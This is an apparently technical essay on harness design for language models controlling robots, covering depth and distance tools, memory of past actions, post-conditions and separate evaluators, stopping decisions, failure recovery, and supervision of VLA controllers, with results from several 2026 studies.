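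With the cursor, Mythos Preview's successes on ten arm tasks rose from 3 to 16 of 50 trials. The cursor returns the distance to one point that the model has chosen, whereas the depth map shows distances across a whole image in colours that the model has to interpret. The compass also returns a single number. If the robot should face 90 degrees and the compass reads 60, the model can work out that the robot has to turn another 30 without judging how far a doorway is from the centre of a picture.

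The crosshair can both help and mislead a model. On a real Go2 in an office, Claude Opus 4.6 used it to notice that the robot was drifting off the line of a hallway, and corrected its course. In another run, the model saw a small bin to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the way was clear. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. The crosshair marks where the camera points, but the model had used it to judge whether the robot's body would fit past the bin.

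When the researchers replaced the camera image with another model's written description, older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently getting something from the image that the description left out, so the results above don't mean that text should replace images.

*Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built around measurements that the model can request. The work began from a failure of Gemini 3.7 Flash when it had only camera images. The model named the correct bowl and plate, then moved the gripper back and forth across 14 cm in six consecutive calls, each time writing that it was centring over the bowl.

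A single image can't settle where the bowl is, because each pixel corresponds to a line of possible positions running out from the camera. A depth reading picks out one point on that line. For a pixel (u, v) with measured depth D, K1 computes

position = T · (D × K⁻¹(u, v, 1))

where K describes the camera's lens and T converts from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. Suppose the bowl appears 120 pixels to the right of the image centre and the lens has a focal length of 600 pixels. At a depth of 0.5 m the bowl is 0.5 × 120/600 = 0.1 m to the right of the camera's axis, but at 1 m it would be 0.2 m to the right and appear at the same pixel.

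The model can also ask K1 to find a named object, measure the gap between an object and the gripper, or suggest grasps. After each movement, the harness reports the motion achieved and the remaining error. In 180 episodes with Gemini, about a quarter of decisions were requests for measurements, and most of these came after the robot had started moving.

The tests used LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that moves the objects or changes the task in familiar scenes. On 60 matched cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.7% with K1, against 16.7% with camera images alone. GPT-6 Astra completed 93.3%, against 63.3%. These figures compare two complete interfaces, which also differed in memory, movement commands and how they handled a model declaring the task finished. With K1, the simulator checked the declaration and let the model continue if it was wrong, whereas with images alone a wrong declaration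 ended the episode.

Li and colleagues tested the measurements and the completion check, separately and together, in 30 episodes with Gemini. The model completed 10% of episodes with neither, 30% with only the measurements, 13.3% with only the check, and 70% with both. Much of K1's advantage for Gemini therefore depended on a completion check that only a simulator can provide. On a real arm, K1 completed eight of nine trials, while a simpler harness with images and the arm's measured position completed one of nine. However, one of the K1 trials involved outside help with judging completion.

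Another test shows that measurements need to stay current. K1 can track points on an object as the camera or the object moves. Gemini never called the tracking tools, but the harness automatically updated every point the model had already measured. When the researchers removed tracking, each measurement expired as soon as something moved, and success fell from 21 of 30 episodes to 12, the largest drop from removing any one group of tools. Removing depth reduced success to 17 of 30, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

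How much depth data helps depends on what it is used for. Lai and colleagues compared depth from a simulated depth sensor with depth that software estimated from ordinary colour images. Using sensor depth instead of estimated depth raised success by 16.4 points in programs that steered the gripper to calculated coordinates, but made much less difference in programs that handed the movement to a VLA. In trials by Huang, Wang and colleagues on a real two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra could pick up and stack blocks without depth data. It repeatedly missed when it tried to fold a towel, but succeeded after it was given depth readings.

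A model can still respond poorly when a tool reports accurate measurements. In one failed episode with K1, the arm made only 26% and then 10% of the movement the model requested, leaving a plate 6.7 cm out of place. The harness reported this each time, but the model kept ordering small corrections until time ran out.

### How much of the past to keep

That model had a record of its failed corrections and didn't use it, but having no record can be worse. Huang, Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra on four layouts of a task that required putting a block in a box. It completed all four when it had a history of its decisions and their results. Without the history, it completed two, and the average number of decisions rose from 27.5 to 66.5. In both failures, the model picked up the block and then repeatedly attempted the same placement. It still received a report of each movement, but nothing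 showed that it had tried that movement before.

The history made no visible difference until something went wrong. In the two layouts that both versions completed, the runs averaged 64 minutes with history and 60 without. In the other two, the runs without history each lasted more than three hours, while those with it lasted 84 and 47 minutes. Four layouts, each run once, are too few to establish the size of the effect.

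Berman and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They shortened the history on 40 arm tasks, with 200 trials per model, keeping the first ten turns and either the last twelve or the last six. Only Opus 4.6 showed a statistically significant drop in performance, and some models improved. The researchers suggest that a long transcript can confuse weaker models, which do better when most of it is removed.

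Both findings can hold because the two tests removed different parts of the record. Agent2Act's model lost the whole record, while the models in the Anthropic test could always see their last six turns, enough to show that a movement had just failed. They also kept the opening turns, because models that lost the first one forgot basic conventions and began to repeat themselves, so only the middle of the episode was missing. The Anthropic test may also understate the harm from forgetting. When the models moved the arm directly, none completed more than 5.5% of these tasks, so if the shortened runs also used direct control, the success rate could not have fallen by much.

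K1's memory test, which ran Gemini on 18 cases, gave a similar result and also showed a difference between text and images. With the last eight exchanges of text, the model completed 14 cases and averaged 33 calls. With only the last one or two exchanges, it completed 13 but averaged at least 70 calls, apparently because it kept repeating itself. Older images did not help. The model completed 15 cases and averaged 28 calls with only the current images, but completed 11 and averaged 47 calls when it also had three earlier rounds of images. The success counts are too small to rank the settings, and four exchanges of text did worse than one, but the difference in calls is large. The model could look up older records in every setting, which limits the harm from a short history.

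Old images do matter when the task depends on something no longer in view. Lai and colleagues used RoboMME, a benchmark in which the robot may have to remember where someone hid an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 51.9% of the tasks with the full video and 30.3% with only two frames.

Auriga's design fits these results fairly well. It stores the complete record outside the model's context, and the model can retrieve any earlier image or movement. The developers found that forcing the model to review its history led to wasted calls, so Auriga adds past events to a report only when those events affect the next command. A report of a failed movement includes a short summary of recent outcomes. If the model then plans a movement to a place where an earlier one failed, Auriga warns it before the robot moves.

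The wording of the record may also matter, at least for small models. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), leaving a failed software tool call and its error message in the transcript made all six small models tested more likely to write exactly the same call again. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, which the models tended to copy, and the error message did little to counteract it. A builder who runs a small model on a robot might therefore do better to record "two placements on the left side of the box failed" than to leave the failed commands in the transcript.

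## Judging whether an action, or the whole task, is finished

Judging whether an action succeeded requires comparing the state of the world with what the action was meant to achieve. A report that the arm moved down 85 mm out of a requested 120, for example, doesn't show whether the robot has the cup. The builder has to specify what should be true after the action, when to check, who or what does the checking, and what the result should include. Ending the whole task is a separate decision, because a robot can carry out every action correctly and still stop too early or too late.

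### Writing the post-condition

A post-condition is a statement of what should be true of the world after an action succeeds. It describes the result of the action rather than the movement. For picking up a cup, a suitable post-condition is "the cup is off the table and between the fingers", because "the gripper has closed" would also be true if the gripper had closed on air.

Benchmarks need precise conditions to score their tasks, so they are a good place to find examples. The benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models in November on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Five of the conditions show how much depends on the wording:

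| Task | Condition for success | What the wording rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a box to a shelf | The box rests on the target shelf, hands away | A box that the hands are still holding up |
| Fit a part onto a cart | The part is fully seated, hand open | A part that is only halfway in |
| Pour water through a coffee dripper | At least 150 ml through the dripper, at most 5% spilled | Reaching 150 ml by flooding the table |
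| Load a washing machine | Every piece of laundry is in the drum | Stopping after the first shirt |
| Play a melody on a toy piano | The last key presses match the melody | An extra note at the end |

"Hands away" also affects when the check can happen, because while the hands are still on the box, a picture may not show whether the shelf or the robot is supporting it.

A robot with only a camera cannot count the millilitres as a simulator can. The builder of a real robot has to choose a success condition that the available sensors can check, or add a sensor. Thea, the harness from Wang and colleagues, accumulated notes about its drawer-opening tool that describe success as a drawer pulled outward with a visible gap, which a camera can confirm. Other results have to be inferred. In one demonstration, a robot dropped an empty bottle into a bin, and the evaluator accepted the drop because the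 bin's opening was centred, the grippers were empty and no bottle was visible outside the bin. All of that would also be true if the bottle had bounced out and rolled behind the bin, so a look inside would have been better evidence.

In Thea, each tool's file contains a post-condition of a few sentences. The harness looks it up by the tool's name when an action needs judging and never shows it to the model that chooses the actions.

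### When to look, and at which actions

When to judge an action depends on what is moving the robot. A program written for one movement ends by itself, so the evaluator can wait for it to end and then choose between "succeeded" and "failed". A vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't signal when it has finished, so Thea judges it after each short segment of movement and allows a third verdict, "in progress", which lets the VLA continue. The run ends when the verdict is "succeeded" or "failed", or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

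The harness calls the evaluator automatically after every manipulation, so the acting model cannot skip the check. It does not call the evaluator after movements of the robot's base, which the acting model must judge itself. In a demonstration where Thea fetched a bottle of orange juice, the evaluator judged only two of the 13 turns, the grasp and the placement. Eight of the others were small base movements, such as 30 cm to the left, and after each one the acting model had to judge from the next camera view whether the robot was close enough.

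### Who judges

Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to choose actions and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus to judge them. The evaluator receives the post-condition and the current observation, but not the acting model's reasoning or its account of what happened. An evaluator that had read the acting model's statement "the cup is now in the gripper" might be more likely to mistake a dark shape between the fingers for a cup.

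Wang and colleagues support this separation by citing research showing that language models correct their own reasoning poorly and favour their own writing. That research dealt with text, so it supports the design only by analogy. Wang and colleagues did not test Thea with an evaluator that could read the acting model's reasoning, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

If context is withheld and the evaluator sees only the current images, it cannot compare the scene before an action with the scene after it. It doesn't need that comparison to judge "the drawer is open", but it does for "turn 90 degrees left" or "push the box 10 cm", where the correct result depends on the starting position. The builder can give the evaluator the earlier image as well, or use commands that name an end state. Images also cannot show how firmly the gripper is holding something. A measured gripper opening, like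 the one in Auriga's receipts, would add evidence without revealing the acting model's conclusions.

### A verdict with a reason

An evaluator that returns only "failed" lets the agent retry but doesn't help it choose a better attempt. Thea's evaluator returns a status, the evidence for it and, after a failure, a probable cause. For one failed grasp, the evidence was that the bottle was still on the table and the gripper had closed without lifting it, and the probable cause was that the robot had stopped too far away.

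It helps to separate the evidence of a failure from its stated cause, because the cause is less certain. A bottle still on the table and an empty closed gripper could also mean that the robot stood in the right place but aimed too far to one side. If the acting model has a distance reading that contradicts the stated cause, it can reject the cause and still accept that the grasp failed.

Wang and colleagues leave the decision about what to do next to the acting model, which has the history and the user's instruction, and the evaluator makes no recommendation. They cite two earlier systems for this division of work: REFLECT (Liu and colleagues, 2023), which summarised a robot's experience to explain and correct failures, and DoReMi (Guo and colleagues, 2024), which detected when execution had departed from the plan.

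In Thea, a verdict of success also updates the harness's scene graph, a list of objects with their positions and relations. The acting model reads a summary of this graph before every decision. After a confirmed pickup, the harness records that the robot is holding the object and removes the object from its old location in the graph. Unconfirmed actions don't change the graph, which protects it from commands that failed, but a false verdict of success makes it wrong. The robot may then drive to another room with an empty gripper while the graph lists a cup in its hand.

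Wang and colleagues are more cautious about verdicts when the harness saves lessons for future tasks. They regard a single verdict as a hypothesis, so the harness draws its lessons from the whole record after the task has ended.

### Testing an evaluator on 90 checkpoints

To measure the evaluator's accuracy, Wang and colleagues took 90 moments from recordings of three robots: the Astribot S1, a wheeled humanoid; the AgileX Cobot Magic, which has two arms on a mobile base; and the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. A third of the moments followed a success, a third came from the middle of an action, and a third followed a failure the robot had not recovered from. Two people labelled each moment after watching the full recording. Qwen3.7-Plus judged each moment from the camera images and the post-condition.

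| True state | Judged "succeeded" | Judged "failed" | Judged "in progress" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| In progress | 4 | 0 | 26 |

The evaluator was right in 93.3% of cases. All six mistakes were false successes, two among the 30 failures (6.7%) and four among the 30 actions in progress (13.3%). These rates are rough because each group had only 30 cases. Four mistakes in 30 are compatible with a true error rate between about 4% and 31%. The evaluator made no mistakes on the 30 real successes, but its true error rate there could still be nearly 10%.

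Wang and colleagues call false successes the harmful kind of error. If an action has failed, a false success prevents the retry that the loop's gain depends on. If the action is still under way, it stops the robot partway, perhaps with a plate still above the table. In both cases the agent issues its next command as if the action had succeeded, and nothing prompts it to recheck.

The 13.3% rate could do more harm than it suggests, because the evaluator may judge the same VLA run many times. If each check of an unfinished action had an independent 13.3% chance of a false success, the chance of ending the action too soon after m checks would be

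P(stopped early) = 1 − (1 − 0.133)^m

which is 35% for three checks and 51% for five. The real figure may well be lower, since an action that has barely begun looks much less like a finished one than an action that is nearly complete.

One remedy is to stop only after two success verdicts in a row. On the same assumptions, five checks would then end an unfinished action about 6% of the time. However, the VLA would have to run for one more segment after finishing, and might disturb what it had just done. The second verdict also adds little if both come from the same blocked view, so a second camera or a gripper reading would be a better check.

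A verdict of success is also less reliable for skills that fail often, which are the ones that most need checking. Suppose an evaluator recognises every real success but also accepts 6.7% of failures. If a skill works 80% of the time, 98% of the attempts the evaluator accepts are real successes. If the skill works only 30% of the time, this drops to 87%, because there are more failures that the evaluator could wrongly accept.

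The test measured the status but not the stated causes, so it doesn't show how often an explanation such as "stopped too far away" was correct. It also included only failures that the robots had not recovered from. If these were more obvious than brief slips, the evaluator would do worse on the full range of failures. However, Qwen3.7-Plus dates from May 2026, and newer models may well judge better.

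### What acting models notice unaided

When there is no separate evaluator, the acting model has to detect an incomplete movement itself. Berman and colleagues' July 2026 test, turn_correction, measures how well models do this with a four-legged robot that rotates too little.

When a robot stops well short of its intended turn, the error is easy to see. If the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, a doorway that should be straight ahead appears 600 × tan 30° = 346 pixels from the centre when the robot is 30 degrees short. At 5 degrees short, the doorway is only 52 pixels off, which a model may accept as close enough. If the robot then walks straight ahead, it will be 26 cm to one side after three metres and 87 cm after ten.

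Claude Opus 4.7's 24-point gain over Opus 4.6 on turn_correction did not extend to every task. With each model at its best reasoning setting, Opus 4.7 also gained 11 points on a task that required returning to the start from memory, but it scored 3% on a course with invisible walls, against 15% for Opus 4.6. Berman and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the model fails, with Opus 4.7 better at correcting its own movements but worse at finding another route when it could not see the obstacle. A combined score can hide a change in either noticing a failed movement or knowing how to respond, because these are separate abilities.

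The 24-point gain on turn_correction may be less precise than it looks. If the 100 trials per condition were spread evenly over the eleven navigation tasks, turn_correction had about nine trials in each condition, and a different result in just two of them would account for most of the gain.

Most models did worse on turn_correction when the researchers replaced the robot's forward view with one from above and behind, because the forward view shows most directly what the robot is facing. Mythos Preview, however, improved with the new view.

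In one of the informal trials on a real Go2, the robot started facing away from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, about 25 feet (7.6 metres) away, and had to walk to within a metre of it. The most common failure, as in simulation, was stopping short. Older models also drifted off course and missed the table, and some of them kept writing that they were getting nearer as the robot moved away.

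A distance reading would make this condition much easier to check. Before every decision, Thea gives its acting model the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. If the table is the nearest thing in front of the robot, a forward reading of 1.8 metres means the robot has stopped too soon. The reading does not identify the obstacle, so the model still needs the image to distinguish the table from a chair.

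In another trial, the robot had to walk one loop around an office's hallways using only its camera. Every model failed. Sometimes the robot walked past the opening where it should have turned. At other times the model judged that the robot was well along the next corridor when it had not entered it. The model then ordered the next turn from the wrong place, and the robot went the wrong way.

An explicit post-condition might have caught that mistake. "There is a wall on each side and the junction is behind me" is a claim about the robot's position, which the model could test by turning to look, whereas "I have turned left and walked forward" only records commands. The check takes several movements, but a model that is wrong about which corridor it is in will misread every view that follows.

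An acting model that supervises a VLA also has to judge movements before they happen. Berman and colleagues gave models three simulated tasks that the VLA, MolmoAct, could not complete alone. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposed movements about as often as they did on tasks where it worked well. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted fewer, which the researchers take as a sign that these models were better at recognising a failing controller, even when they couldn't correct it.

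Too much distrust of the VLA also did harm. On the standard tasks, where the VLA's proposals were usually sound, Mythos Preview overrode them more often than it should have and finished behind Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Wrongly judging a proposal to be a failure does more harm here than adding an extra attempt, because the model replaces a good movement with a worse one. Yet Mythos Preview was the only model to complete a substantial share of the three unfamiliar tasks. How much a model should distrust the controller depends on how often the controller is wrong, which the model has to find out as it works.

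These results date from July 2026, and robot control has improved sharply since then. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that relative capability on its index rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months. In the November tests by Artificial Analysis, every model walked the humanoid to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, so stopping short of a visible target is no longer a failure to expect from every model. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because the November models had practised each task five times and kept their notes and code, while the Go2 models had not.

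### Deciding to stop

In the basic loop, and in Thea, the task ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Thea's evaluator judges each manipulation, but no component checks the closing message, such as "The drink has been delivered." For their experiments, Wang and colleagues had people watch the recordings and decide whether each task had succeeded.

Even when every action is correctly judged successful, the task may not be finished. The robot may have grasped the wrong bottle perfectly, or knocked over the first object while placing the fourth. The task needs its own post-condition, checked against a new observation at the end. In *Robo-Harness K1*, a completion check of this kind accounted for much of the benefit, although the simulator supplied the correct answer.

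Lima and colleagues, at DFKI, found that their acting model, o3, occasionally explained how to do a task the robot could do, then ended the run without moving anything. They added a second model, o4-mini, as a "goal completion critic". It reads the user's request and the log of the run, including the acting model's notes, its actions and their results. If it finds an explanation but no serious attempt, it can prompt the acting model to continue.

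The critic reads the robot's reasoning, which Thea's evaluator is not allowed to read, because it has to judge whether the robot made a genuine attempt. The log can show whether the robot tried ten times or never moved, which a picture of an untouched table cannot. But the log is weaker evidence about the result. If the "pick" skill wrongly reports success, the critic reads about a genuine attempt with a good outcome and has no image to check it against. A builder worried about both missing attempts and false reports of success needs to check both the log and an image. Lima and colleagues did not measure how often the critic was right.

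A critic that always asked for more would be no better than having no critic, so Lima and colleagues instruct theirs to let the agent stop when the goal is impossible, when repeated physical failures have blocked progress, or when going further would need the user's consent. The agent should then report the failure and its cause. When a user told the researchers' farm robot to fly to Paris, the agent refused and explained that it could not fly. It also refused to do a somersault, but then offered driving patterns that it could not perform either.

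An agent can also stop at an arbitrary point when nobody has defined the end of a task. In simulation, the farm robot interrupted its work when its battery ran low, drove back to its shelter and recharged. The instructions gave no target charge level, and the agent stopped charging at 80%, 90% or 100% on different runs. Each choice was defensible, but an operator planning a day's work needs to know the level in advance. Stating a target in the instructions would make the level predictable.

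Stopping too late can destroy a finished result. In a made-up example, a robot arm has stacked five blocks, and the model notices that the top one is 3 mm off centre. It nudges the block, looks again and finds another small error. If each nudge has a 10% chance of toppling the tower, five nudges have a 41% chance of toppling it. A condition such as "five blocks stacked, each within 5 mm of centre, gripper clear" would give the model a reason to stop after its first look. The toy piano task in the Artificial Analysis tests carries the same risk, because any key press after the melody is complete spoils it.

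In the pseudocode of the basic loop, a separate stopping decision replaces the line that ends the task as soon as the model makes no call:

```
if there is no call:
    verdict = judge(task_condition, fresh_observation)
    if verdict is "met": stop, report success
    if blocked(log) or checks_used == limit: stop, report what is missing
    context = context + [verdict, its reason]    # go round again
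```

The first test checks the state of the world, as Thea's evaluator does, and the second checks the log, as the DFKI critic does. The limit is needed because the judge can be wrong. If it wrongly reports a failure at this point, the robot goes back to a task it has already finished, and without a limit the robot could keep adjusting the tower until the blocks fell.

A robot may have to travel to get a fresh observation. In their longest test, Lima and colleagues asked the indoor robot to move all objects to table 2. After the last delivery, it drove back to table 1 to check that nothing was left there. Lima and colleagues note that the trip was not strictly necessary, but the robot had last seen that table some time before, and the instruction covered every table in the room.

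## Choosing the next command after a failure

Once an action has failed, the language model has to decide what to do about it. Thea has no scripted recovery routines. Its model puts each recovery together from its ordinary tools, using the evaluator's stated cause and the advice in each tool's description on what to try after a failure. For any agent of this kind, the possible responses come down to six:

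| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the command | The failure looks random, and another attempt does no harm | The command can never work |
| Adjust the command | The robot came close, and the model knows by how much it missed | Small corrections to a bad approach |
| Change position or tool | The target is out of reach, or one method keeps failing | Giving up a good position |
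| Replan | The world differs from what the plan assumed | Abandoning a sound plan |
| Ask a person | The robot lacks information or can't physically fix the problem | Delay, and work for the person |
| Stop | More attempts could do damage, or the robot has run out of options | An unfinished job |

Repeating a command is the simplest response, but it is less likely to work after each failure. In the earlier example, one step in ten is impossible from where the robot stands, and the other nine succeed on 89% of attempts. After one failure, the chance that the step is impossible rises from 10% to 50%, and after two, to 90%. One repeat is therefore reasonable in this case, but after a second failure the robot should change something.

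Retrying is also risky when an attempt can do lasting damage. Suppose a robot is reaching for a glass on a shelf, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a 5% chance of knocking the glass off and breaking it. A robot that keeps trying will get the glass 86% of the time (0.30/0.35). But if the grasp can't work, five more attempts still have a 23% chance of breaking the glass. Whether to retry therefore depends on why the attempts are failing as well as how many have failed.

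### One failed grasp, four causes

Wang and colleagues list four possible causes of a failed grasp: the robot did not reach the object, it missed, something blocked its view, or it dropped the object. In a made-up example, a robot with Thea's tools tries to take a bottle from a table and ends up with an empty gripper.

If the bottle was out of reach, the arm stopped at full stretch, perhaps 15 cm short, and would stop there again if the model repeated the command. The model should call `move_base("forward", 0.15)` and then repeat the grasp. Thea's saved notes on opening drawers include similar advice, to move forward before retrying if no gap appears.

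If the robot's fingers closed two centimetres to the right of the bottle, and the bottle is still standing within reach, the model should aim two centimetres further left. Driving forward would give up a good position. If the second attempt also fails, the model should try another method. Thea's grasping tool can run on a program that a language model writes or on either of two trained policies, and these are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way.

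If a grasp fails when a cereal box hides all but the cap of the bottle, another attempt would rely on the same guess about where the rest of the bottle is. The model should have the robot tilt its head or step sideways to get a better view, or move the box, before it reaches again.

After a robot drops a bottle, the bottle is no longer at the position recorded in the plan. Another grasp there will fail however accurate it is, so the robot has to look for the bottle on the table and then on the floor. If the bottle has rolled under a cabinet, the robot may need a person to fetch it. If it was glass and has broken, the robot should stop, report the breakage and keep its wheels away from the pieces.

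A single picture of an empty gripper is consistent with all four causes. When the model can't tell them apart, the best next command is often to gather more information, such as by looking at the table from another angle. This uses a turn but moves nothing on the table, whereas the wrong recovery may knock the bottle over.

### Thea against other systems

Wang and colleagues ran Thea and five other systems on the same wheeled humanoid, the Astribot S1, to test whether this kind of recovery helps.

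| Level | Task | Trials per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put one object from a table into a basket | 20 |
| 2 | Put every object on the table into the basket | 20 |
| 3 | Drive to a table, fetch a named object and deliver it to another table | 15 |

Three of the systems compared with Thea, ACT, LingBot-VLA-V2 and π0.5, were trained policies that control the robot without a language model choosing the steps. Each learned from 200 demonstrations per task. The other two used GPT-5.5, as Thea did. One was a version of SayCan, which picks one skill at a time but isn't told whether the last one succeeded. The other followed CaP-X, in which the language model writes a program to control the robot and revises it over several turns.

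Thea had the highest success rate at every level, with a small lead at level 1 that had widened by level 3. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead at level 2 to retrying failed grasps, and at level 3 to adjusting the robot's position before a grasp and again if the grasp failed. The trained policies did not detect failures partway through a task, so they never recovered from them.

SayCan and CaP-X had the same tools as Thea, and ACT and π0.5 also power Thea's manipulation tools, so Thea did not win through better individual skills. However, Wang and colleagues set up all the baselines themselves and had more reason to tune their own system than the others. The samples are also small, at 15 trials each. With success rates near 50%, two methods would have to differ by about 35 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

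The trials also do not isolate the effect of the choice of recovery. SayCan could reposition the robot with the same tools, but it received no verdict on its last skill, so it may not have detected the need to reposition. CaP-X did receive feedback, including text on what had changed in the scene and whether the task was complete, so the mere presence of feedback cannot explain Thea's advantage over it. That advantage may come from checking after each action instead of after a whole program.

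### Recoveries that fail

Models newer than GPT-5.5 still repeat actions that fail. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues, who built the Agent2Act harness, reported that Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all scored zero on a simulated task of stacking bowls. The main reason was that they kept trying to grasp a bowl by its rim and used up their allowed steps without finding a way to hold it. The same models scored between 0.67 and 1.00 out of 1 on stacking blocks, so they evidently understood stacking.

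More feedback might not have helped, because a model that knows its grasp failed still needs an idea of what else to try. Huang and colleagues blame most of the failures in their manipulation tests on a poor understanding of how to handle particular objects. In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to hold a pot and approached it with badly aligned grippers. When the researchers added explicit advice on grasping, it took the pot by both handles and held it more steadily. This is a single example, but it suggests that a builder who knows how a tool tends to fail should write the alternatives into the tool's description. (Without a record of earlier attempts, GPT-6 Astra also repeated failed placements, but in the bowl task the models had that record.)

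A failed attempt can also leave the robot with a harder problem. When GPT-6 Astra tried to put a coin into a slot in the same study, it missed and the coin landed flat on the lid of the box. The model tried repeatedly to pick it up again and never managed it, so the mistake was irreversible for this robot even though nothing had broken. A coin lying flat gives the fingers almost no edge to grip, and pressing down on it again only repeats the problem. A person might slide it to the edge of the lid first, and a robot can pick up the thin card in the LEAF benchmark the same way.

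An agent can correct an error more easily before it lets go of an object. *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated run in which GPT-6 Astra, working from one demonstration, had to put a coin into a bank. Three times, its camera images showed that the fingers had failed to hold the coin. The model adjusted the height of the grasp and the fingers' overlap with the coin until it had a stable pinch. Above the bank, it detected that the slot was slightly to the right, so it moved the coin sideways a few millimetres at a time, lowered it, and released it only once the coin was seated. The researchers selected this run, but the average over 50 layouts was also high, at 78 points out of 100, with 37 full scores. The average was 16 in the benchmark's own test of GPT-6 Astra, which used a different harness and no demonstration.

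Adjusting a command also fails when the route is the problem. In one of the navigation tasks that Berman and colleagues ran in July 2026, a four-legged robot could see its goal, but invisible walls blocked the direct path. When the robot walks into such a wall, it covers less ground than the model commanded, as it would if its feet had slipped. A second command to walk forward makes up the distance lost to a slip but doesn't get the robot past a wall. The model has to infer from the lack of movement that an obstacle the camera doesn't show is in the way, keep track of where it is and plan a way around it.

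Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3% on this task, and Opus 4.6 scored 15%. With perhaps nine attempts each, the gap may reflect little more than one run. It is more reliable to conclude that both models scored very low. A camera view from behind and above tended to help, probably because it made the robot's own position easier to track.

A stuck robot can keep trying until its budget runs out in simulation, but in the real world it may damage itself or its surroundings first. In October, *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on matching simulated and real tasks at three levels of difficulty. The model succeeded in 10 of 15 easy trials in one setting and 12 of 15 in the other, and in 10 of 21 medium trials in each setting. It never succeeded at the hardest level, which included unscrewing a bottle cap. Some of the failed simulated trials ran out of budget. Some of the failed real trials ended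 because the robot could not complete the task, and others ended in a protective stop.

The decision to stop can't rest with the language model alone, because a model that wrongly predicts its next attempt will work may keep trying instead of calling a "stop" tool. Thea has a failure budget, which halts the loop after too many failures. In the notes published with Thea's code, Wang and colleagues warn that the harness is not a certified safety system, and that emergency stops, motor limits and collision avoidance must remain independent of the model.

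### Correcting another controller

So far the language model has been responding to its own failures. When it supervises a VLA, it also has to decide when to overrule a controller that may know better. Whether this helps depends on how good the VLA is to begin with. Let p be the share of episodes that the VLA completes alone, g the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues, and h the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils. Supervision then changes the success rate by

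(1 − p)g − ph

Suppose the supervisor turns 30% of the VLA's failures into successes and 5% of its successes into failures. If the VLA alone succeeds half the time, the supervisor raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points (15 gained, 2.5 lost). If the VLA alone succeeds 90% of the time, the supervisor lowers the success rate by 1.5 points (3 gained, 4.5 lost).

This fits Berman and colleagues' results with the VLA MolmoAct. On 40 familiar kitchen tasks, with 200 trials per model, every language model supervising MolmoAct did worse than MolmoAct alone. MolmoAct was usually right, so changing its commands was more likely to cause a failure than prevent one. The older models lost most of MolmoAct's performance, while the best supervisors kept most of it but still fell well short of MolmoAct alone. The researchers counted a proposal as followed only if the model passed on all seven numbers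 of the movement unchanged, so some of the proposals counted as not followed may have had only harmless edits. But Mythos Preview's frequent overrides did reduce its successes.

MolmoAct alone completed none of the three unfamiliar tasks, so adding a supervisor could not lower its success rate. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 all improved on that result as supervisors, but one success in 36 trials was enough to do so. Only Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of trials.

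*Body and Soul* (2026), published in November, provides newer evidence and enough detail to apply the formula. The study ran a trained policy from Xiaomi on 200 simulated household scenes, alone and with GPT-6 Astra supervising:

| | Policy alone succeeded | Policy alone failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded with supervision** | 104 | 37 |
| **Failed with supervision** | 11 | 48 |

The success rate rose from 57.5% with the policy alone to 70.5% with supervision. The supervised system succeeded in 44% of the scenes where the policy alone had failed, but failed in 10% of the scenes where the policy alone had succeeded. If the 44% and 10% rates stayed the same, supervision would lower the overall success rate once the policy alone succeeded in more than about 82% of scenes.

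Not all 37 gains came from good corrections. In ten of them, the supervisor neither reworded the instruction nor took over, so the policy produced every movement under the original instruction. Some of these gains may be luck, since a policy that fails in a scene once may succeed there the next time. Luck may also explain some of the 11 losses. In another 12 gains, the supervisor reworded the instruction but the policy still produced every movement. Rewording is a mild correction because it leaves the movements to the policy, which was trained to make them. To separate successful corrections from luck, the study looked for gains in which the policy got stuck on a particular part of the task, the supervisor intervened on that part, and the robot then completed it.

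The effect of an earlier harness that the study tested depended on how well the policy performed alone. With GPT-6 Astra, the harness raised the score by 29.2 points where the policy alone scored 30.0%, but lowered it by 2.0 points where the policy alone scored 60.0%.

A supervising model can also do worse by relying too much on the controller. Liu and colleagues reproduce published scores for a system from September 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra reviews and corrects movements proposed by π0.5. On ten simulated tasks, π0.5 alone averaged 24 points out of 100, GPT-6 Astra alone 39, and the two together 63. On putting bottles in a bin, the combination scored 100, against 80 for π0.5 and 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But on sorting objects, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 alone and only 71 with π0.5, which scored 25 alone. A builder with both models could let GPT-6 Astra choose, for each task, which of the two moves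 the arm. However, most of the GPT-6 Astra scores come from five layouts per task, which is too few to establish which model does better on each task.

### Learning from earlier attempts

Much of the recent progress in recovery comes from models making better use of their failures. Berman and colleagues gave models repeated attempts at simple simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum or keeping a pinball in the air. Older and newer Claude models did about equally well on the first attempt, with Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overtook them on later attempts because they changed their approach after seeing what had gone wrong. Mythos Preview was an exception, since many of its first attempts at the pendulum were already good. A test that allowed only one attempt would have missed most of the improvement between these generations.

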